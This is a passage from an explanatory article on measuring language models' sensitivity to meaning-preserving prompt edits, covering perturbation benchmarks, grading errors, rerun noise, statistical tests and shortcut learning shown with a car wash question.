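For classifiers based on BERT, Xu and colleagues found a $\rho$ of 90.9 percent on news articles and 83.8 percent on film reviews, meaning that the average word could flip the labels of about 9 percent of the articles and 16 percent of the reviews. The most damaging 0.1 percent of words could flip up to 39 percent of the article labels and 49 percent of the review labels. The full count took 197 hours on a graphics processor for the news articles alone. A faster version uses gradients to try the most promising swaps first and stops after a run of failures. It misses some flips, so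 it can make a classifier look slightly more robust than it is.

A $\rho$ of 91 percent offers little protection against an attacker. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, it means that an average sentence has roughly 2,700 words, any one of which can flip the model's answer. Xu and colleagues built an attack from the 50 most damaging words and kept only the edited sentences that an automatic measure rated as similar to the originals. The attack still succeeded on 83 percent of the news articles and 94 percent of the reviews.

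Neither kappa nor rho measures over-sensitivity by itself, because the table counts every flip, including those where the new word changes the meaning. Even after the similarity check, human raters thought 13 percent of the successful attacks on news and 7 percent of those on film reviews had changed the correct label. People should therefore check a sample of the flips before counting them as failures.

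### One stray word in a question

BERT is much older and smaller than the models behind today's chatbots, whose weights most users can't see. Users can still add a word to many questions and compare the answers with and without it. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven models and 900 questions, adding one irrelevant word such as "banana" or "purple" at the end. Accuracy fell from 64.7 to 60.3 percent for GPT-5-nano and from 59.1 to 45.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also fell for the other five models, though one of those drops was small enough to be chance. Polite words such as "please" usually did less harm. They lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy to 63.3 percent and had no significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

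These figures come from an unusual setting in which the models had to answer with a single token. When Shimgekar and colleagues let them answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. The result is therefore most relevant to systems that need a one-token answer, such as a program that sorts messages automatically, and much less relevant to ordinary conversation. A person might also wonder whether a "banana" at the end of a question was part of it.

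### A broad test of natural edits

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested eight main models on six multiple-choice benchmarks with 15 kinds of edit. The edits fall into four groups:

- **Word-level edits** add typos or stray spaces, drop common words, and merge or split words.
- **Padding** puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Added text** gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
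- **Paraphrases** change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

The table shows five of the models. Each drop is in percentage points and comes from the most harmful edit in its group. The figures are from the October 2026 version of the paper. Other work may quote an earlier version. Tran, for example, gives the largest loss of accuracy as 12 percent, but it is about 21 in the October version.

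| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level drop | Padding drop | Added-text drop | Paraphrase drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

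The word-level drops come from many changes to the text, not from one changed word. GPT-5's worst result came from typos, and the default setting gives each word a 50 percent chance of having one. Claude Opus 4.5 did worst with runs of extra spaces scattered through the text, while spaces around punctuation lowered its score by only 0.19 points. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos for two of the open-weight models, accuracy generally fell as typos increased, so a single typo probably does much less harm than the table suggests.

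The results also don't show that GPT-5 is more fragile than Claude Opus 4.5. The 95 percent confidence intervals for their word-level drops overlap, at 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

Some of the edits may not have been harmless. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions with the riskiest edits, and it found only five that had lost something essential. In some of these, the edit had split a phrase such as "greater than". Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94 percent of the time. GPT-5 approved nearly everything, so most of the disagreements were probably over edits that the experts rejected. That would fit Tang and Qu's finding that models miss many faulty test pairs that people reject. If up to 6 percent of these edited questions were damaged, they could explain part of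 a drop of 6 to 9 points.

On HumanEval, a benchmark of programming tasks, word-level edits reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2 to 0.9 percent, mainly because the model copied the broken words into its code. For example, it wrote "numbe r" for a variable called "number". Such a program can't run, even if the model understood the task.

A single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. A ranking counts as changed even if only two neighbouring models swap places, so this figure sounds worse than it is. Rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, with 1 meaning identical, and one swap between neighbours among six models still gives 0.94. For 13 of the 15 edits, the average correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91, equivalent to about two or three swaps. The other two edits, padding with quotation marks and padding with line breaks, changed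 the rankings more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. A small lead on a benchmark is therefore a weak reason to prefer one model to another.

Written reasoning reduced the loss of accuracy only a little. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without it on three of the most harmful word-level edits. Without reasoning, accuracy fell by 2.79 points, from 92.00 to 89.21 percent. With reasoning, it fell by 2.38 points, from 93.02 to 90.64 percent. These drops are smaller than the 6.49-point drop in the table partly because they average the three edits instead of taking the worst. GPT-5, used as a grader, also rated the reasoning slightly lower after the edits, so the edits may make the reasoning worse too.

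### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

A model may get a question wrong because the question is hard or because of its wording. Brittlebench separates these causes by asking each question in several wordings and splitting the variance of the results (how much they differ from their average) into a part due to difficulty and a part due to wording.

Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $p_i$ be the share of wordings in which the model gets question $i$ right, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_i$ over all $N$ questions. Variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Since $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, squaring the scores changes nothing, so the total variance is $\bar p - \bar p^2$. For the same reason, the variance within one question is $p_i - p_i^2$, or $p_i(1-p_i)$. Adding and subtracting the average of $p_i^2$ splits the total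 in two:

$$\underbrace{\bar p - \bar p^2}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^2 - \bar p^2\right)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{wording}}$$

The difficulty part is zero if the model does equally well on every question. The wording part is zero if no question ever changes between right and wrong. Here is an example with four questions in four wordings:

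| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | $p_i$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

Nine of the 16 answers are right, so $\bar p = 0.5625$ and the total variance is $0.5625 \times 0.4375 = 0.246$. The wording part is $(0.1875 + 0.25)/4 = 0.109$, which leaves 0.137 for difficulty. Wording therefore accounts for $0.109/0.246$, or 44 percent, of the variance. Question D adds nothing to the wording part because the model always gets it wrong. The model may still give a different wrong answer each time, which this method can't detect.

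In Brittlebench, the wording share of the variance was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. The share can be one half even when wording changes few answers. Suppose a model always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets each of the other two right in half of the wordings. The total variance is 0.0099 and the wording part is 0.005, so the share is 51 percent, although wording affects only two questions.

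The share also depends on the edits, since harsher ones increase it. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once, so the share includes any changes that would have occurred on a rerun of the same prompt. It is therefore an upper limit on the effect of the edits. It is useful for comparing models on the same edits, but it is not a fixed property of a model.

Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparison, because a model can look more stable simply by making fewer errors. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variants in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* and found that higher average performance went with lower variance. Some of this is arithmetic when answers are scored right or wrong. The variance of each score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a right answer, so it is 0.25 when a model is right half the time and 0.0475 when it is right 95 percent of the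 time.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of rewriting on 23 models. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but rearranged the sentence, for example by turning "Abraham Maslow proposed the idea" into "The idea was proposed by Abraham Maslow". They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; SQuAD, a test of answering questions from a passage; and AMEGA, a test of giving clinical advice.

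| Benchmark | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop with new structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, percentage points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, percentage points | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models depend more on particular words than on sentence structure. The MMLU result supports this less than it appears to, because many of the synonyms were probably not harmless. A model wrote them, replacing several words at once, including words in the answer options. In the question about Maslow, it changed the right option from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which removed part of what the question was testing. The structural edits changed only the main clause, and only where a grammatical rule applied, so they usually altered much less of the text.

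Other results from the study fit this explanation. Larger models lost more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and drop, and the ranking of the 23 models hardly changed. One would expect this if the edits spoiled a similar set of questions for every model, because a model that answers more questions correctly has more right answers to lose. GPT-OSS-120B fell by 9.7 points from 86.1 percent, while Llama 3.2 1B fell by only 0.9 points from 25.7 percent, which is about the score from guessing among four options. On SQuAD and AMEGA, though, larger models tended to lose less.

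Brittlebench also included a paraphrase that changed the vocabulary but kept the structure. Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.83 points on average over six benchmarks, compared with 9.3 points on MMLU in the study by Kostić and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.08 points and both Llama 3.1 models improved, but GPT-5 lost 4.83. Although the benchmarks differ, a gap this large is probably due more to the quality of the synonyms. Carefully chosen synonyms do little harm to most of these models on average, so a tester who finds a large drop should read the edited questions before attributing it to the model.

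### Why stable accuracy can hide changed answers

A harmless edit can turn right answers into wrong ones and also turn wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy shows only the difference between the two. Suppose that in a test of $N$ questions an edit breaks $b$ right answers and repairs $c$ wrong ones:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{c-b}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{N}$$

If $N$ is 1,000 and the edit makes 60 right answers wrong and 55 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, even though 115 answers have changed. Tran found this pattern when swapping confusable words such as "their" and "there". The swaps had almost no net effect on the accuracy of any model tested, but they changed about fifty of each model's answers.

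Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, studied the effect in much newer models. They put irrelevant text made of invented words before each question and estimated the chance of a right answer from 20 runs with such text and 20 without. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in that chance for question $i$, the average of $\Delta_i$ is the change in accuracy. The paper defines instability as the average of $|\Delta_i|$, which ignores the direction of each change. If one question falls from 90 to 40 percent and another rises from 40 to 90, the average change is zero but the instability is 50 points.

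The table gives results from July 2026 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All figures are percentages or percentage points. The last column gives the average drop among the tenth of questions with the largest drops. Zhang and colleagues subtracted an estimated noise floor from the last two columns, because repeated runs of the same prompt also differ. Gemini ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and the other models ran without reasoning.

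| Model | Original accuracy | Average change | Instability | Drop in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case. Its average accuracy did not change, but on the worst-affected tenth of questions its chance of answering correctly fell by almost 20 points. The added text was 10,000 tokens long, a much larger edit than one word, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also showed some instability with only 10 added tokens.

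Reasoning helped more here than in Brittlebench. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the drop in the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. Reasoning may have helped more because the irrelevant text left the question intact, while Brittlebench's typos and missing words damaged it. However, raising the reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce the drop in the worst tenth for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

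A report on harmless edits should give accuracy before and after the edit, along with how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. It should also count wrong answers that changed to different wrong answers, since these are flips too. Changes from wrong to right are also a problem, because a user who chose the original wording would get a wrong answer to a question the model could answer.

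It is hard to predict which answers will change. Zhang and colleagues found that ambiguous questions were no more likely to be affected than clear ones. Answers tended to change more when a model was already unsure, but the link was modest. On MMLU-Pro, changes in one model's answers were on average uncorrelated with changes in another's, so a list of fragile questions collected from one model is of little use for testing another.

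## Separating real sensitivity from grading errors and chance

A flip may come from the model, from chance, or from the program that grades the answers. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, found an extreme case of grading error while testing whether a wrong hint misleads a model. Their grading program marked 154 of 400 answers right without the hint and none of 400 with it, an apparent loss of 38.5 percentage points. They then read all 800 answers and found that every one was correct. The prompt had told the model to cite its source after the answer, and the program treated the citation as part of the answer. The model added the citation more often when the prompt contained the hint, so the apparent loss came from a change in formatting.

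### The case against the graders

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such errors are common enough to account for much of the published evidence on sensitivity. They tested four small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, all with greedy decoding. Each question appeared in 12 templates, which differed in the instructions and, on the multiple-choice benchmarks, in the option labels and the requested answer format.

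They then compared two ways of grading. On multiple-choice questions, the usual rigid method takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability, without using any written answer. This can go wrong when a template requires a reply such as "I have chosen option B", because the most probable next token is then "I", and the probabilities of the options may be a poor guide to the model's choice. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the rigid method counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". The alternative method gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and used it to judge whether the two answers matched.

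The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With rigid scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 with the judge, but 12 scores spread that widely would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so this is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

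Rankings became more stable too. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rigid scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open-weight | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open-weight | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open-weight | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Hua and colleagues also report higher correlations when using the judge, such as 0.90 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. But those correlations include the commercial models, which the rigid method couldn't score on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Adding models that are clearly better than the rest makes a ranking easier to reproduce, so the fair comparison uses the same four models for both methods. In that comparison, the GPQA Diamond rankings remained quite unstable even with the judge.

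On MATH, the conventional grader did as well as the judge. This grader is also a program, but it simplifies algebraic expressions before comparing them, so it marks a right answer correct even in an unexpected form. A tester therefore doesn't need a model judge if a program accepts all the reasonable ways of writing the answer.

### What better grading leaves unexplained

Hua and colleagues had three students check the judge's grading. For each benchmark, the students graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. They mostly agreed with the judge. By their grading, the 12 answers to a question were either all right or all wrong for only 73 percent of the questions. That share ranged from 88 percent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, to 52 percent on GPQA Diamond.

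Hua and colleagues take the 73 percent as evidence that the template hardly matters, but on the other 27 percent of questions, changing the template changed whether the answer was right. Even on ARC-Challenge, the figure was 14 percent. Gemma 2's accuracy stayed so steady there because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

The 27 percent sounds worse than it is, because each question had 12 chances to change. If each template had an independent 2.6 percent chance of producing a deviant result, about 27 percent of questions would show at least one.

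The study also varied only the template, not the content of each question. It is good evidence that rigid grading exaggerates over-sensitivity to instructions and formats, but it has no bearing on under-sensitivity, such as when models fail to switch answers between the two versions of a CORE-100 pair.

A model judge that replaces a rigid grader may itself be sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 model judges two versions of the same instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and ran each version twice. On factual statements, a judge's verdicts under the two wordings agreed 5.7 points less often, on average, than its verdicts in two identical runs. When the judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, the gap was 18.1 points. These judges had no reference answer, so their task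 was harder than the one Hua and colleagues set. Matching an answer to a reference is probably safer than rating quality on a scale, but the tester should still check it.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Even with a perfect grader, some answers will change when the identical prompt runs again. The flip rate on these reruns is the noise floor. Most of it usually comes from sampling, and setting the temperature to zero removes that part but often not the rest. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

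The cause is rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. If it adds 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because it doesn't have enough digits to keep the 0.1 in the sum. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, so other people's requests can slightly change the scores of the next tokens. When the lab kept the order of the additions the same, all 1,000 texts came out identical. This slowed the computation. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Someone who uses a commercial model over the internet can't apply this fix.

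Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent in one run and "have" had 43.91 percent. On different hardware, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent, and the two answers differed from that word on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that run-to-run variation was negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

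A model in reasoning mode writes much more text before answering, so it has more chances to hit a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware configurations. Across these configurations, the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 competition problems, and 1 point on MATH500, which has 500. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format brought both standard deviations close to zero.

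The noise floor can also be very low. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 150 tasks that required calling a software function with the right arguments. Over ten runs at temperature zero, only 0.7 to 2.7 percent of the tasks changed between right and wrong. The researchers also tried four harmless changes to the prompt, such as removing extra spaces, and concluded that the variation from wording was 11 to 58 times as large as the variation between reruns.

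That ratio is misleading. It divides the spread of results on single tasks by the spread of the average over 150 tasks, and averaging alone shrinks a spread by a factor of about $\sqrt{150} \approx 12$. The paper's other figures allow a fairer comparison. When answers score 0 or 1, the change between two runs is −1, 0 or 1, and its square is 1 whenever the result flips. As long as the average change is small, the variance of the changes is therefore roughly the flip rate. Squaring the standard deviations for single tasks gives these estimates:

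| Model | Flips between identical runs | Flips between two wordings (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The wording mattered for two of the models, but for Llama 3.3 70B, changing it caused no more flips than running the same prompt again. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, reports a similar result. Lists of small flaws extracted with a paraphrased prompt overlapped with the original lists by 0.75, while lists from two runs of the original prompt overlapped by 0.68. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once, so their results don't allow this comparison.

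### A worked example

Suppose a tester makes a harmless edit to 1,000 questions. The edit turns 40 right answers wrong and 25 wrong answers right, so accuracy falls by 1.5 points and 6.5 percent of the results flip.

McNemar's test checks whether the fall in accuracy could be chance. It ignores the 935 questions whose correctness stayed the same. If the edit did no harm on average, each of the 65 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. One would expect 32.5 in each direction, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{65}/2 \approx 4.03$. The observed 40 is 7.5 higher, or 1.86 standard deviations. With $b$ for right answers that became wrong and $c$ for the reverse, the test statistic is the square of that number:

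$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{15^2}{65} \approx 3.5$$

The corresponding p-value is about 0.06, meaning that an edit with no average effect would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6 percent of the time. This is slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the test gives only weak evidence of a real drop.

An interval is more informative. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends calculating it from the change on each question. For $N$ questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

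$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{b+c}{N} - \left(\frac{c-b}{N}\right)^2\right]} \approx 0.0080$$

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which puts the drop between −0.1 and 3.1 points. If the original accuracy was 80 percent and the tester treated the two versions as unrelated sets of questions, the interval would run from −2.1 to 5.1 points. That interval is more than twice as wide because this calculation doesn't account for most questions giving the same result both times.

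Suppose the tester reruns the original prompts and 4 percent of the results flip. About 40 of the 65 flips could then have happened without any edit. The flip rate with the edit is 2.5 points higher, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.5 to 4.5 if we treat the two flip rates as independent. So the edit probably changes some answers, even though it is unclear whether it lowers accuracy. Both can be true because McNemar's test measures only the imbalance between flips from right to wrong and flips from wrong to right. With 100 flips each way, its statistic would be zero.

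Subtracting the noise floor doesn't always work, however. Let $p$ be the chance of a right answer to the original question and $q$ the chance after the edit. Two runs of the original differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and a run of each version differs with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. The edit therefore adds

$$(q-p)(1-2p)$$

to the expected flip rate. When $p$ is 0.5, this is zero whatever $q$ is. An edit that takes the model from a 50 percent chance of success to certain failure would add no flips at all. The remedy is to run both versions several times and compare $p$ with $q$ directly, as Zhang and colleagues did with 20 runs of each.

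Bellibatlu and colleagues found the same problem with their judges. On the coherence task, DeepSeek V4 Flash was less consistent than Claude Haiku, even though rewording lowered its agreement by only 5.4 points, compared with 20.6 for Claude Haiku. DeepSeek gave the same rating in only 67 percent of identical reruns, so its agreement had less room to fall. Across the two wordings, it gave the same rating 62 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for Claude Haiku. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the drop when a judge agrees with itself in less than 90 percent of identical reruns.

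### The checks in order

1. Verify that the edit preserves the meaning before running the model. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, turned 100 arithmetic problems into 4,473 tests this way. For most kinds of harmless edit, one check asked a model whether the new text entailed the original and another whether the answer was unaffected. The second check is necessary because a problem with an extra condition still entails the original but may have a different answer. People should also read a sample, since model checkers miss many faulty edits. An early version of JudgeSense included an instruction that reversed the meaning of the answers, which made consistent judges look inconsistent.

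2. Read the flipped answers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), one piece of grading code could take any capital letter standing alone as the model's choice, a rule that can pick up the word "I". The researchers found the resulting error only by comparing the raw outputs in pairs. Pagadala and colleagues looked at 12 answers that their grader had marked wrong and found that six gave the right number with a unit or description, such as "115 students". It is worth reading some answers marked right as well, without knowing which version they came from. A tester who rereads only the failures will find only mistakes that lowered the score.

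3. Rerun the original prompt with the same model and settings. When Pagadala and colleagues repeated an identical test of a Qwen3.5 search agent, its accuracy went from 29 to 25 percent. If they had reworded the prompt for the second run, those four points would have looked like an effect of the wording.

4. Use a second grader, preferably a different kind of program or a model from another company. Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, and the results for six of the seven models hardly changed. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation across templates was 0.020 when the same model judged its answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini did. If an effect appears with only one grader, the tester should read the answers on which the two disagree.

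5. Report intervals. If they are too wide, averaging several runs can help. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks. With one run per model and no pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Pairing the results by question reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. These intervals still leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that intervals of this kind contain the true value less often as the amount of data grows, because more data narrows the interval without removing the judge's bias.

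## Finding out whether the model has learned the wrong cue

After ruling out grading errors and chance, a tester needs to find out why the model fails. One common reason is that it has learned to rely on the wrong cue. A cue is any feature of the text that a model uses to choose its answer, whether or not the answer should depend on it. In the car wash question, the short distance is a cue for walking. This cue is usually a good one, since people who ask how to travel 50 metres seldom need to bring a car.

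Training pushes a model towards right answers, regardless of how it reaches them. If a superficial cue nearly always agrees with the fact that matters, a model can do very well by using the cue alone. For example, if there are only two possible answers and the cue agrees with the fact in 95 percent of cases, a model that uses only the cue will be right 95 percent of the time.

| Test | Model that uses only the cue | Model that uses the fact |
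|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 95% | 100% |
| Questions where cue and fact disagree | 0% | 100% |
| Minimal pairs with the same cue in both versions | 50% | 100% |

A model that scores 95 percent by following the wrong cue fails every time the cue points to the wrong answer, even though its errors may look like occasional slips. A small test can miss the problem. About 36 percent of the time, a set of twenty ordinary questions will include none where the cue and the right answer disagree ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$), and the model will then get a perfect score.

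A wrong cue can also make a model both under-sensitive and over-sensitive. The model keeps its old answer when an edit changes the fact but leaves the cue in place, and it changes its answer when an edit changes the cue but not the fact. If a tester finds both failures, they may therefore have the same cause.

This problem is usually called shortcut learning, a name that comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). Much of the early evidence came from image recognition. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises the finding that networks tend to learn the easier features when those are enough to classify the training images correctly. For example, a network may use the background of a photograph and then label the same object differently in different surroundings.

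### Why the failure is abrupt

Most models don't ignore the fact completely. They give some weight to both the fact and the cue, and the answer depends on which weighs more. In the simplest account, each piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. For the car wash, let $s$ be the log-odds of "walk" against "drive", $c(d)$ the pull towards walking at distance $d$, and $k$ the pull towards driving because the car has to be there:

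$$s(d) = c(d) - k$$

The most likely answer is "walk" when $s$ is above zero and "drive" when it is below. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which $k$ is 3 and the pull towards walking falls by 2 with every tenfold increase in distance:

| Distance | $c(d)$ | $s(d)$ | Chance of "walk" when sampling | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 | 3 | 95% | walk |
| 100 m | 4 | 1 | 73% | walk |
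| 1 km | 2 | −1 | 27% | drive |
| 10 km | 0 | −3 | 5% | drive |

The log-odds fall by the same amount at each step, but the greedy answer changes only once, between 100 metres and 1 kilometre. Someone who sees only the answers might think something special happens there. Sampling makes the change more gradual, though the chance of "walk" still drops from 73 to 27 percent in one step.

With $k = 7$, the same model would answer "drive" at all four distances. It would pass the test while still weighing distance against the need for the car, so a stronger cue could change its answer.

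### The car wash at 14 distances

Li and colleagues report that all four chat assistants in the original social media post recommended walking, and that only five of the 53 models in a follow-up test by the company Opper AI answered correctly every time. Li and colleagues then ran a more precise experiment on seven open-weight models, whose probabilities they could read directly. They asked the question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and recorded the log-odds of "walk" against "drive" before the model could write any reasoning. For comparison, they asked whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop, where distance should decide the answer.

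In the table, a positive score favours walking. If a model treated the car as a strict requirement, its car wash score would stay below zero at every distance. If it treated the requirement as one more piece of evidence, the car wash curve would have a similar shape to the coffee curve but be lower.

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift | Coffee: first "drive" | Car wash: first "drive" |
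|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

Six of the seven models favoured walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, although the car is just as necessary at 10 metres. At that distance, the need for the car did lower Qwen3-4B's score by 13.9, but the remaining 12.8 still makes "walk" about 360,000 times as likely as "drive". Anyone who saw only this model's answers would conclude that it had ignored the purpose of the trip.

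GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly at every distance, but its score also fell as the distance grew. Its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so a modest shift was enough to keep the car wash score below zero. The sweep suggests that its answers depend on the same two factors as the other models' answers and happen to be correct, though on the original question alone it would look like the only model that treats the car as a requirement.

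Li and colleagues describe the two curves as having the same shape, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. Any two curves that fall over the same range tend to correlate, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The shift also isn't very constant. For Qwen3-8B it averaged 4.9 but was 8.8 at 10 metres. The firmer result is that distance changed the answer to a question where it should have made no difference.

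The six failing models did about as badly on two similar questions, one on filling the tank at a petrol station and the other on replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop. Across all three questions, they got 9 of 108 prompts right. The tyre question is a poor one because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea, and Li and colleagues use it elsewhere as an example of an unmet requirement. Without it, the models got 3 of 72 right.

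A cue can influence a model without causing any errors. In another sweep, Li and colleagues varied the price charged by a cheap shop that couldn't provide the service the customer needed. The scores moved with the price, but five of six models rejected the shop at every price from $0 to $500 because the requirement outweighed the price.

Users can't usually see the log-odds of commercial models, but they can vary the strength of a cue and check whether the answers change. In the looser set of prompts that preceded CORE-100, 19 scenarios had versions with a strong, medium and weak cue. The car wash, for example, was 50 metres away, a ten-minute walk away or about two miles away. The requirement was the same in each version, but average accuracy across 14 models rose from 70.0 percent with the strong cue to 76.1 percent with the medium one and 84.3 percent with the weak one.

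### Familiar riddles and puzzles

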